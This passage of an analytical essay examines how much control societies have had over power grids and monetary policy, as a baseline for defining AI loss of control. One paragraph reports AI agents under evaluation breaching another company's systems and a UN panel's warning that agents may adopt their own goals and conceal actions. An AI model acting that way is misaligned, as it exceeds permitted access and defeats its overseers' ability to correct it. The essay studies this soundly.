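# How much control societies have had over the systems they depend on, and what that means for defining loss of control to AI

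## The question and the basic terms

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people become unable to direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built. People can lose only as much control as they had, so what it could mean to lose control to AI depends partly on how much control societies have had over the other systems they depend on. A society depends on a system, in this sense, if the system is an arrangement of machines, firms, rules and people whose failure would quickly harm most of the population. Modern societies already rely on large systems of this kind that no single person understands or commands, such as electric power grids, financial markets and the supply chains that bring food to shops.

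Researchers disagree about whether people had control over technology in the first place. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 30 countries and international organisations help to review, describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control", with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Regaining control implies that someone once had it. In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee (2021) rejects that assumption: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Lee argues that technology evolves much as species do, with engineers supplying the mutations.

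Which side is right matters to lawmakers. Companies that follow the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI must assess loss of control as one of four systemic risks. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must "always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Humans can't retain control they don't have, and a duty to retain it is hard to enforce unless someone has described what that control consists of.

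Measuring loss of control also depends on how it is defined. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the evidence in 19 studies of AI behaviour, but first had to choose a definition. They counted control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and they excluded cases in which people gradually hand their decisions over to AI. On that basis they rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. A different definition would have changed which evidence counted. Any definition also needs a baseline level of control against which to measure the loss.

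### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writers on the subject discuss losing control without first establishing what control is. They propose defining control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a range of such states, such as an office temperature between 18 and 22 °C.

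They attach two conditions. First, the goal must be plausibly attainable. This rules out travelling faster than light, and also winning the lottery honestly, since a person may manage that once but cannot do it reliably. What counts as attainable changes with time and resources. Landing someone on the moon was a fantasy for most of history but had become a reasonable government project by the middle of the twentieth century. Second, the goal must not be a foregone conclusion. Someone whose goal was for the sun to rise every morning would always succeed but would have no control, because the sun would rise whatever they did.

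The sunrise condition matters for judging history because it makes every claim of control depend on what would have happened otherwise. A government that takes credit for a year of steady food prices has shown control only if prices would have moved without its actions. The words "plausibly" and "reliably" are less precise, and Chin and colleagues deliberately leave them to whoever sets the goal. A claim of control therefore means little without a stated goal and success rate. One water company might promise a working supply on 95 percent of days and another on 99.9 percent, and both could keep their promise and say they are in control.

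Control is also relative to the goal. Chin and colleagues express this as a function, where f(g, s) = yes when the means s will reliably achieve the plausible goal g. A person or organisation controls g if it has at least one such s available. It may control g but not another goal h, even where h is a smaller step on the way to g. For example, a shepherd with a dog can bring the herd to the right pasture without being able to place any particular sheep. Nobody has absolute control over anything, in the sense that success is certain and every part obeys, so we can infer very little from its absence in a power grid or a market.

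### What control requires

Control requires four things. First, someone must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail. A retailer whose shops lose money can change its stock or close the shops and sell online. If its managers cannot bring themselves to do either, they have lost some control, even though the tills and delivery vans work perfectly.

Reaching a goal takes a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing a system's state, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off and reads again, so each reading picks up the effect of the last action. Failure at any step breaks the loop. The deciding step also needs some model of the system, as the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970. A thermostat's model is only that running the heater warms the room.

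Ashby had earlier supplied another requirement, called requisite variety. A controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones. Suppose a thermostat can only turn a heater on or off, and the weather can be cold, mild or hot. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C on cold days by turning the heater on, and on mild days by leaving it off. On hot days the room overheats either way, even though the sensor is accurate and the loop runs as designed, because the thermostat has no way to cool the room.

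In general, suppose that d different disturbances would produce d different outcomes whichever single response a controller always used. A counting argument shows that a controller with r responses cannot reduce the number of outcomes below d/r. The thermostat has two responses to three kinds of day, so d/r is 3/2. There must therefore be at least two outcomes, and the room will be at the wrong temperature on at least one kind of day. Adding an air conditioner provides a third response, which makes a single outcome possible.

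Control also depends on the controller's strength and speed. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year can't keep a room warm, however strong the heater is. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a controller can do from what it will do. In a blizzard, a powerful heater that someone has set never to run at full power leaves the room as cold as a weak one would.

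The last requirement, that the parts of a system pull in compatible directions, applies wherever the parts are people, though it hardly arises for a thermostat. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company sets routes, rules and bonuses, and its drivers decide how to drive and unload. The company controls its deliveries as long as the drivers' goals are compatible with its own wherever the two interact, so a driver's plan to learn the guitar after work is irrelevant. Wide discretion lets drivers find a way round a closed road, but it also gives them more ways to work against the company. Chin and colleagues hold that an organisation often cannot maximise both the range of its responses and the alignment of its parts. That trade-off is likely to be much harsher for a national food supply, which includes thousands of independent firms, than for one fleet of trucks.

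### Prediction, ownership, benefit and influence

Prediction can be mistaken for control. Astronomers can predict an eclipse many years ahead but cannot move it. A thermostat has no weather forecast, yet it holds a room at 20 °C because it has a response to each change in temperature. The definition that Uuk and colleagues use therefore calls for some caution. They combine prediction and steering, reasoning that people cannot reliably control a system whose actions they cannot predict. That does not follow in general. It may well be true of a capable AI agent if nobody has prepared responses to the range of things it might do, but then the lack of responses is as much the problem as the lack of prediction.

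Owning a system and benefiting from it are also different from controlling it. A railway shareholder owns part of the railway but cannot stop a train, which a driver can do without owning any shares. Lee compares an engineer's pride in a design to a shopper's belief that a bag of groceries is a personal accomplishment. The shopper benefits from centuries of work on farming, cars and trade but directed none of it.

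Influence is the hardest of these to tell from control. Lee suggests that teenagers may have done more than software engineers to shape Facebook. If so, they had great influence over it, but no teenager decided what Facebook should become and then made it so. Steering is deliberate influence on where a system goes, and it can fall well short of control. Someone who writes to a legislator about a bill is steering in a small way, with no assurance of the result. Steering becomes control to the extent that it reliably achieves what the person steering intended.

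### One actor, many actors and public policy

The delivery company has managers who can say what it is trying to do, but many of the arrangements people rely on have no one who can. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, addresses this in an essay for the Internet Governance Project by distinguishing three orders of control. First-order control belongs to a single agent that keeps itself going or pursues a purpose, such as a person who eats when hungry or a guided missile homing in on the target its user chose. Second-order control arises among many autonomous actors who depend on what the others do. Their interactions produce languages, laws, bureaucracies and the price system, which coordinate everyone but which no individual directs. Third-order control is public policy, through which people act collectively on those interactions to change the overall result. Mueller describes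 it as very indirect and available only where enough people dislike an outcome and political institutions let them act together. Policymakers also have imperfect knowledge and interests of their own.

Second-order control is hard to fit into a definition based on goals, because it is unclear who set the goal. Chin and colleagues allow goals that nobody ever stated and that an observer infers from behaviour, such as the goal of the field of mathematics to discover mathematical truths. That seems too permissive for a price system, because an observer could call whatever the market did its goal and conclude that the goal had been met. A historical test needs a goal that some person or body held beforehand. By that standard, the price system coordinates people without anybody controlling it, and control in the strict sense has to come from particular firms and operators, or from public policy.

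Mueller believes that AI changes none of this. He argues that machines have no values, that humans set their objectives, and that an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people is out of control only in the way that a runaway train is. Events in 2026 cast doubt on his claim about objectives. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned afterwards that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Mueller's three orders do not depend on his claim about objectives, though, and the runaway train is a fair example of lost control. Chin and colleagues' definition depends on whether people still reach their goals, regardless of the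 machine's objectives.

### The machine and the outcome

Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern control of the AI itself. The EU Code describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", wording that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, and the UN panel's definition is similar. Chin and colleagues distinguish this from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They observe that other authors often imply that the first loss leads to the second without explaining how.

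Losing control of a machine and losing control of a system that society depends on can happen separately. When people swamp a court with fake evidence made by AI, the court can become unable to decide cases properly, even though every chatbot involved may have done exactly what its user asked. Air Canada lost control of a machine when its chatbot issued discounts against company policy, but the airline as a whole carried on. The two losses probably become harder to separate as a machine takes over more of the work behind an outcome. If an AI system ran a country's entire power grid, losing control of the AI and losing control of the electricity supply could be nearly the same event.

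The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Researchers can study control over a model by testing the model, and control over outcomes by examining records of blackouts, prices, shortages and shutdowns, which societies have kept for a long time.

### Five questions about any system

"Does society control this system?" is too coarse a question to put to such records. It divides into five:

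1. Can the society hold the system to a target, keeping a measured quantity close to a chosen value?
2. Can it move the system by a lever, a variable that it sets directly in order to shift others that it cannot set?
3. Can it halt the system on purpose, wholly or in part?
4. Can it redirect the system, changing what the system does or how it is built, over years?
5. Who can do each of these things?

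The answers may differ widely even for a system as small as the central heating of an apartment block. The caretaker can keep the boiler water at a set temperature and can warm all the flats together, but can't warm one flat alone. Shutting the boiler down does little harm in July but risks burst pipes in January. The owners can replace it with a heat pump, given a year or two and a majority willing to pay. A tenant can do none of this. If the boiler's controls fail, the caretaker loses control of the heating, while the tenant loses heat but had no control over it to begin with.

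## Holding a quantity at a target: electric power grids

Electric power grids are the strongest historical case of control over a system that societies depend on. Their operators hold one measured quantity, the frequency of the alternating current, close to a target of 60 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. They state the goal in advance, and anyone with a suitable meter can check the result. Success also requires active correction, because the frequency would otherwise leave its target within seconds of a large power plant failing.

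### Why supply must match demand from second to second

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. Conventional generators are heavy spinning machines, and all those on one interconnected grid turn in step. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the extra energy comes from the machines' rotation and slows them down, according to Iowa State University's *AGC (Chapter 9 of W&W)*, a set of lecture notes on grid control. The machines speed up when customers draw less. The grid's frequency follows the machines' speed, so measuring it anywhere shows whether supply matches demand across the whole grid.

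The rate of change follows from a short equation:

M × dω/dt = Pm − Pe

Here ω is the machines' speed as a fraction of normal, Pm is the mechanical power going into them and Pe is the electrical power coming out, both as fractions of their capacity. M measures their inertia, in seconds. Suppose M is 10 seconds and a plant fails, leaving a shortage of 2 percent of capacity. The speed then falls by 0.02/10, or 0.2 percent, each second. On a 60 Hz grid that is 0.12 Hz per second, so after five seconds the frequency would be about 0.6 Hz too low.

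Customers' equipment offsets a little of this, because electric motors draw less power as the frequency drops. As a rule of thumb, total demand falls by 1 percent for every 1 percent fall in frequency. If nothing else responded, the frequency would have to fall from 60 to 58.8 Hz to close a 2 percent shortage, and protective relays would start disconnecting customers well before that.

### From inertia to markets

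Four layers of response prevent this. The first is the inertia of the spinning machines. It slows a fall in frequency, which gives the other layers time to work, but it can't stop the fall.

Governors respond within seconds. A governor is a device on a generator that measures the machine's speed and opens or closes its steam valve or water gate. Its droop setting determines how strongly it reacts. With a droop of 5 percent, typical of conventional plants, a 5 percent change in frequency (3 Hz) would move a generator across its full range of output. A fall of 0.1 Hz therefore makes a 100 MW generator add about 3.3 MW. Many large batteries have a droop of 1 percent, according to *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), an annual assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids. A 100 MW battery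 with that setting and enough charge would add about 17 MW for the same fall.

Governors react only while the frequency is off target, so they halt the fall below 60 Hz without bringing the frequency all the way back. Automatic generation control restores it to 60 Hz over the following minutes. A computer in each control room calculates how much more or less power its area should produce and sends new settings to selected plants. Human dispatchers and electricity markets work more slowly still. They determine which plants will run in the coming hours and which will stand in reserve, so that the automatic controls have spare capacity when the next plant fails.

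### How separate control rooms balance one grid

Electricity networks began as isolated systems, each of which balanced its own supply and demand. Their owners gradually linked them so that an area short of power could draw on its neighbours. The links made shortages harder to locate, because all the connected areas share one frequency. Control room operators who see a low reading know that some area is short of power, but not which one.

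Engineers led by Nathan Cohn solved this by adding a second measurement, the flow of power on the lines that cross the area's border. If the frequency is low and the area is exporting less than it agreed to, the shortage is at home. If the frequency is low and the area is exporting more than it agreed to, the shortage is elsewhere and the area is already helping. The area control error (ACE) combines the two measurements:

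ACE = ΔP + B × Δf

ΔP is the area's actual exports minus its scheduled exports, in megawatts (MW), and Δf is the actual frequency minus the target. B, the frequency bias, converts hertz into megawatts. Ideally, B equals the combined response of the area's governors and customers to each hertz of deviation. Without B, the frequency term would be tiny compared with the export term, because exports can be off by hundreds of megawatts while the frequency is off by hundredths of a hertz.

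For example, an area with a bias of 500 MW per Hz might be scheduled to export 200 MW but export only 150 MW while the frequency is 0.02 Hz low.

ACE = (150 − 200) + 500 × (−0.02) = −50 − 10 = −60 MW

The negative sign means that the area is short of power, so its computer signals its generators to raise output by 60 MW. This is exactly the right amount if the cause was 60 MW of new demand inside the area. The area's own governors and customers had already covered 10 MW of that demand, and its neighbours had covered the other 50 MW, which is why exports fell by 50 MW.

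The neighbours, treated as a single area, have a bias of 2,500 MW per Hz. They are sending out 50 MW more than scheduled, and the frequency is the same 0.02 Hz low. Their error is 50 + 2,500 × (−0.02) = 0, so their computers make no further change to output. As the first area raises its output, the frequency recovers and the neighbours' governors automatically withdraw the extra power.

The whole grid balances even though each control room uses only its own measurements. One area's exports are another's imports, so the ΔP terms across the grid add up to zero, and the sum of all the errors is the total bias multiplied by Δf. If every area brings its own error to zero, Δf must therefore be zero, and each area's exports are back on schedule. Reaching this point requires consistent schedules, working meters, intact lines and enough spare generation. The values of B don't have to be accurate,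 although poor values make areas respond to one another's imbalances along the way.

Operators achieve all this without controlling the path the power takes. In an example from the Iowa State University notes, one area schedules 100 MW to a second area and 50 MW to a third. In fact, 120 MW flows to the second and 30 MW to the third, because electricity divides among the lines according to their physical properties. The first area still exports 150 MW in total, so its control error doesn't change.

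### How well operators have held the target

The clearest sign of trouble in NERC's records is deliberate load shedding, in which operators disconnect some customers to prevent a larger blackout. NERC counts how many hours each year operators on the North American grid had to do this.

| Year | Hours of operator-initiated load shedding | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22.4 | California heat wave and wildfires, Hurricane Laura |
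| 2021 | 70.5 | Winter Storm Uri |
| 2022 | 56.5 | June heat wave, Winter Storm Elliott |
| 2023 | 0 | None |
| 2024 | 0.4 | Generator failure in Wisconsin, after which replacement units also failed |

The total is about 150 hours in five years, or 0.34 percent of the time. The rest of the time, operators kept supply and demand in balance without ordering anyone's power off. NERC also found that the response to sudden frequency changes was improving on the Texas and western grids and was stable on the eastern and Québec grids. Batteries explain much of the improvement in Texas, where their capacity grew from 1,307 MW in January 2022 to 10,027 MW in December 2024. In some disturbances, they provided more than 70 percent of the total response.

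NERC both writes the standards and assesses the results, so it has some interest in reporting good ones. But hours of load shedding are hard to manipulate, and the bad years are visible. A more serious limitation is that the measure covers only the bulk grid, which carries power over long distances, and not the local wires that run to homes. Operators can keep the grid balanced even when many customers lose power. Hurricane Helene, for example, cut off more than 4.7 million customers in September 2024 without causing any operator-initiated load shedding.

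Keeping a grid's frequency on target can conflict with supplying everyone who needs power. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, operators shed 23,418 MW of demand to hold the grid together. This kept the frequency under control but left a large number of people without power in freezing weather, including people who needed it for heating.

Winter storms also offer a rough test of whether human decisions make a difference. Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 forced operators to shed 5,400 MW of load. Regulators then investigated the failures and required plants to prepare for cold, and when storms of fairly similar severity hit in January 2024, operators shed none. NERC credits those efforts in part. The comparison is some evidence that the rules worked, though the 2022 storm brought more freezing precipitation and sharper drops in temperature.

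NERC's 2026 edition found that the grid remained reliable in 2025, the American Public Power Association reported, but the margin for error shrank. The forced outage rate, the share of conventional generating capacity that is unexpectedly unavailable, rose to 9.2 percent from a historical norm of 7 to 8 percent. Old coal plants and gas plants that now start and stop more often than they were designed to account for most of the increase, according to Utility Dive. Having fewer plants in reserve weakens operators' control of the grid, even in a year without a serious failure. Robb (2026), NERC's chief executive, testified in March that electricity demand is growing faster than supply.

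### From voluntary to mandatory standards

The rules behind this performance came largely from two failures. On 9 November 1965 a correctly functioning relay with too low a setting disconnected a heavily loaded line in Ontario. Power surged onto neighbouring lines, which disconnected in turn, and about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States lost electricity. Utilities responded by founding NERC in 1968, and its members followed its standards voluntarily for nearly four decades.

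On 14 August 2003 several power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. The alarm software in the local utility's control room had failed, and the operators did not realise it for more than an hour. By the time they understood the state of their network, they could no longer stop the cascade of failures, and about 50 million people lost power. The operators had ways to reduce the strain on the lines, but the first step of the control loop had failed, so they did not reliably know what was happening.

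Investigators found that the utility had violated several of the voluntary standards. In 2005 Congress passed a law that made reliability standards enforceable, and in 2006 federal regulators put NERC in charge of them. The first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. It took two very large blackouts, 38 years apart, to bring about this change, which is a good example of what Mueller calls third-order control, or control through public policy.

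### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity shortly after 12:30 pm on 28 April 2025. The blackout was the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years and the first there to result from excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

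Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Unlike frequency, it varies from place to place, so operators have to manage it locally. They do this through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering useful energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Long lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded, so operators connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb it.

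Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. Power later began to oscillate on the grid, and the French and Spanish operators followed a joint procedure to calm it. The procedure worked, but it also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some of the reactors that lower voltage, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and didn't have enough time.

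| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnected across Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency fell, and Spain and Portugal began to slip out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnected |
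| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

The last time in the table comes from Digital Substation, a trade publication, and the other times come from ENTSO-E. A more detailed timeline in Enlit World puts the final separation from France and Morocco almost three seconds later, just before 12:33:24.

The three trips removed 2,010 MW, about 8 percent of Spanish demand. Continental Europe keeps enough frequency reserves to withstand the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the shortage alone need not have made the grid collapse. But the generators had also been absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected pushed the voltage up further, and the higher voltage caused more generators to disconnect.

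Automatic defence plans in both countries then disconnected pumps and customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. ENTSO-E found that the plans could not stop this blackout because its cause was overvoltage. Shedding demand may have raised the voltage further, since it reduces the load on lines and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

Restoration was much slower than the collapse, which took 32 seconds from the first of the three trips. Crews used plants that can start without outside power to energise small separate networks, and then joined these together. Some of the first attempts failed, but Spain had eight of these networks running by 15:30, Power Peak Digest reported. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 04:00, about 16 hours after it.

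### What failed in Spain

The panel found no single root cause. The grid fell short of nearly all the requirements of control at once, some by more than others.

Sensing was patchy. Small solar installations disconnected in large numbers as the voltage rose, and Digital Substation notes that local network operators had no real-time view of their output. The official system for grading incidents was also too slow to register the excess voltage that brought down two national grids. It recognises a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, and a chapter of the final report, reproduced in a blog post titled *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), records that voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its nominal value for 16 seconds.

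The operators' model of the grid was also incomplete. Their calculations that morning showed that the grid could survive the loss of any single line or generator, which is the standard security test. That test doesn't cover a chain reaction in which generators disconnect because others just have.

Requisite variety was also missing, because the defence plans included a response to too little generation but none to a rapid rise in voltage. The reactors were too slow as well, since they take minutes to connect, which is fast enough for the slow changes of an ordinary day but not for a change that takes seconds. Spain had 42 percent of its reactor capacity idle but could not connect it in time.

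The most serious weakness was probably a conflict between how generators were protected and how the grid was run. Owners set their generators to disconnect at high voltage to protect the equipment, which is reasonable for each plant on its own. But Spanish rules allowed the grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 (Meyer-Tien, *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*). In Portugal, the grid's upper limit was 420. Some Spanish generators also disconnected too early because their settings broke the rules.

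Spain's rules for normal operation had a similar defect. Most wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Conventional plants were supposed to help regulate voltage, but some did not deliver what the operator asked for and faced no financial consequence.

The panel's findings support the conclusion that Spain had let a large share of its generators run without responding to voltage. They don't support the broader claim, made by some commentators, that renewable energy in general was to blame. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), ENTSO-E's summary of the investigation, describes the remedies as already technologically deployable, so holding the voltage was achievable, but nobody had put the means in place.

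At 12:33, Spain's grid operators lost control of the frequency, which they had been holding until then. For voltage, it is more accurate to say that they had controlled slow changes but never fast ones, and that no previous day had exposed the gap. When a system fails suddenly, people may have lost an ability they had, or they may be finding out that they never had it.

### Data centres as a new disturbance

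North American operators have also found a gap recently. In 2024 a transmission line fault caused data centres drawing about 1,500 MW to disconnect from the grid at once. NERC compares the effect to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning, since either event leaves the grid with far too much generation. Utility Dive reported that another line fault on the eastern grid cut demand by 1,800 MW in February 2025.

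Data centres disconnect like this to protect their computers. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) describes how they have battery backup, on-site generation and electronic controls that can move them off the grid very quickly. When a fault disturbs the voltage across a region, many facilities can switch to their own supply at once. Each one keeps running, but the grid has to absorb the sudden loss of their combined demand. Spain's generators disconnected for much the same reason, though in that case the grid lost supply.

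The existing layers of control can partly handle a sudden loss of demand. The loss raises both the frequency and the area's exports, so governors cut output and the area control error turns positive. In the 2024 event the voltage and frequency rose quickly, but the overall effect on the grid was limited. NERC is worried because the events are growing and were not predicted. Its trustees recorded in April 2026 that planning studies had failed to predict any of the losses it had analysed since 2022, according to the minutes in *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). Operators lacked an adequate model of how data centres behave when the grid is under stress.

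NERC first tried recommendations, sending the industry a list of good practices in September 2025 and asking companies what they were doing. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) reports that the companies generally lacked sufficient processes, based on their replies. That document, dated 4 May 2026, is a Level 3 alert, the most urgent kind NERC issues. It was only the third such alert, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The earlier two concerned cold weather and the electronics that connect solar, wind and battery plants to the grid.

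The alert sets out seven essential actions, including better models of data centres, better instruments to record what the facilities do, and changes to protection and control. Most of that work has to happen in advance because the drops and oscillations NERC has observed take only seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses" (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026).

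NERC also lacks direct authority over data centres. Its alert went only to the companies that own, plan and operate the grid. NERC has proposed a new category, the "Computational Load Entity", that would bring the largest facilities under mandatory standards. Until it has that authority, it depends on grid companies to impose conditions on some of their biggest customers.

### People set the targets and machines act

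In the first seconds after a power plant fails, machines run the grid using settings that people chose earlier. These include the target frequency of 60 Hz, how steeply each governor should respond, how much power each area should export, and the voltage at which a generator may disconnect. Machines act on these settings many times a minute without human approval. A test of control that required a human decision at each step would therefore classify every well-run grid as out of control.

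In Spain, one weak point was that people had to connect the reactors. More human involvement in the final half minute would not have helped, because people had no time to act. Reactors that connected automatically might have slowed the rise in voltage, and generators that responded automatically would have done more. The panel therefore recommends faster automatic voltage control.

When people delegate the action to machines, they still have to use their judgement to choose the settings and the rules. Delegation works on a grid partly because the machines are simple. A governor follows a fixed rule that an engineer can read, test and change, and it can't adopt a different one by itself. Even so, someone has to check the settings. The Spanish generators that disconnected too early did what people had set them to do, but nobody had made sure that those settings suited the grid as a whole.

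The rules also have to keep up with the equipment, and the record on this is much weaker. In November 2020 NERC reported on a series of incidents in which large numbers of solar plants had suddenly cut their output. Most of these incidents fell below the thresholds in NERC's rule on reporting such events, which were designed for conventional power stations. Work on a revised rule began in May 2023, and only 32 percent of the vote in the first industry ballot supported it. The final version reached NERC's trustees for adoption in June 2026, more than five and a half years after the original report.

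That change affected only a reporting requirement. Over roughly the same period, from 2020 to 2024, NERC recorded 16 incidents in which solar, wind or battery plants unexpectedly cut their output by more than 500 MW. A large data centre can add its demand to a region within about two years. NERC's trustees have since accepted a plan to speed up the writing of standards. Although a governor corrects an error in seconds, people can take years to notice that its instructions are out of date and agree on new ones.

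## Moving a system by one lever: money and financial markets

A central bank has only indirect control over an economy, whereas a grid operator can send a power station a new setting and expect its output to change. The bank sets one variable, an interest rate, and millions of borrowers, employers and shoppers then decide for themselves how to respond. It uses this lever mainly to influence inflation, the rate at which prices rise over a year.

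The US Federal Reserve (the Fed), the European Central Bank and the Bank of England all aim for inflation of 2 percent. Their record is a good deal worse than a grid operator's, and it is about as easy to check, because they announce the target in advance and statistical offices publish the results.

### From the policy rate to inflation

The chain starts with the federal funds rate, the rate at which American banks lend to one another overnight. This is itself a market price, which the Fed steers by setting other rates around it. The Fed pays banks interest on the money they keep with it, 3.65 percent in late December 2025, so they have little reason to lend for less. It also offers to borrow overnight from a wider group of lenders, which puts a floor under market rates, and to lend against safe collateral, which puts a ceiling on them. The floor was then 3.50 percent and the ceiling 3.75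 percent.

The Fed controls the federal funds rate almost perfectly. It moved its target range three times in 2025, and the rate stayed inside the range all year, according to the New York Fed's *Open Market Operations during 2025*. The range is only a quarter of a percentage point wide, and the rate responds to a change the same day. Misses are rare and brief, as in September 2019, when a shortage of cash pushed the rate slightly above its range.

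The link to ordinary lending is looser. American banks move their prime rate, the benchmark for many credit cards and small business loans, by the same amount as the Fed and at almost the same time, but long-term rates depend more on what lenders expect over many years. Between September and December 2024, the Fed cut its rate by a full percentage point, while the average rate on a new 30-year mortgage rose from about 6.1 to about 6.9 percent. People who already have a fixed-rate mortgage may feel no effect for years. The economist Tomas Havranek and co-authors pooled 1,447 estimates of how interest rates affect house prices in 45 countries and found stronger effects where mortgage markets are more developed. They also found that researchers under-report insignificant results, which exaggerates the average effect.

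Effects on spending and prices are harder to measure because the Fed sets rates in response to the economy's outlook. If it raises rates and inflation stays the same, the rate rise may have done nothing, or it may have cancelled an increase in inflation that the Fed expected, as the National Bureau of Economic Research explains in *Estimating the Macroeconomic Impacts of Fed Policies*. Good control can hide its own effects in this way. With a thermostat, for example, the heater runs hardest on the coldest days and the room stays at 20 °C, so someone who saw only the heater's output and the room's temperature would find no connection between them.

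Romer and Romer (2023), in *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, dealt with this by reading the records of Fed meetings from 1946 to 2016. They looked for occasions when officials thought the economy was running at about its normal level but decided that inflation was too high, and accepted that lowering it might put people out of work. They found nine such decisions to tighten policy, and one deliberate loosening in 1972. They then estimated how far the economy departed from the path predicted from its recent behaviour.

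The last three rows of the table give their results for one tightening, in which the federal funds rate rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Each range extends two standard errors either side of the estimate, calculated from their reported statistics.

| Variable | Delay | Size of the effect | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight rate | Same day | Moves with the Fed's target range | Misses are rare and small |
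| Rates on new loans | Same day for many floating rates, variable for long-term loans | The prime rate moves one for one | Mortgage rates can move the opposite way |
| Unemployment | Starts after 5 months, peaks after 27 | Rises 1.6 points | 0.7 to 2.5 points |
| Output (real GDP) | Starts after about 6 months, peaks after 27 | Falls 4.4 percent | 2.3 to 6.5 percent |
| Consumer price inflation | Starts after about a year, peaks after 27 months | Falls 1.8 points | 0.3 to 3.4 points |

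The margin of error is about half the size of the estimate for output and more than four-fifths the size of the estimate for inflation. After the tightenings of 1968, 1974 and 1978, inflation generally rose, often substantially. The lever isn't reliable if the wrong result followed in three of the nine cases, though other forces, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s, may have outweighed its effect.

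The delays are less controversial. *Transmission of US monetary policy to the labour market* likewise finds that the first visible effect on unemployment comes after about one year and the largest after about two. These delays make the lever awkward to use. Romer and Romer warn that because a rate rise keeps working for many months, a central bank that tightens until inflation has fallen as far as it wants will probably have tightened too much. The bank therefore has to use a forecast to decide when to stop.

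Economists still disagree about how strong the lever is. Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues combined nearly 5,000 estimates from 409 studies in *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests*. On a simple average, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates lowers output by about 1 percent after two years and the price level by 0.75 percent after four to five years. These estimates suffer from publication bias, because researchers are more likely to report results that are statistically significant and fit the theory. Correcting for this bias reduces the average effects to about 0.25 percent for output and 0.15 percent for prices, and the fall in prices is unlikely to exceed 0.25 percent. *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025) reports similar bias in research on inflation targets and on emerging economies.

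These numbers are hard to reconcile with Romer and Romer's. By the corrected estimates, a three-point rate rise would leave prices at most about 0.75 percent lower than otherwise. The tightenings Romer and Romer studied lower inflation permanently by about 1.5 points, which would leave prices roughly 4 percent lower after five years. The gap may come partly from what each group measured. The typical study follows a rate rise that fades within two years, whereas Romer and Romer chose moments when officials stopped tolerating existing inflation. Such a change can alter what people expect, and therefore the prices and wages they set.

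### The Volcker disinflation

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed in August 1979, and in October the Fed began its most famous tightening of monetary policy. The official annual averages show what followed.

| Year | Consumer price inflation (%) | Federal funds rate (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| 1980 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| 1981 | 10.3 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
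| 1982 | 6.2 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| 1983 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 |

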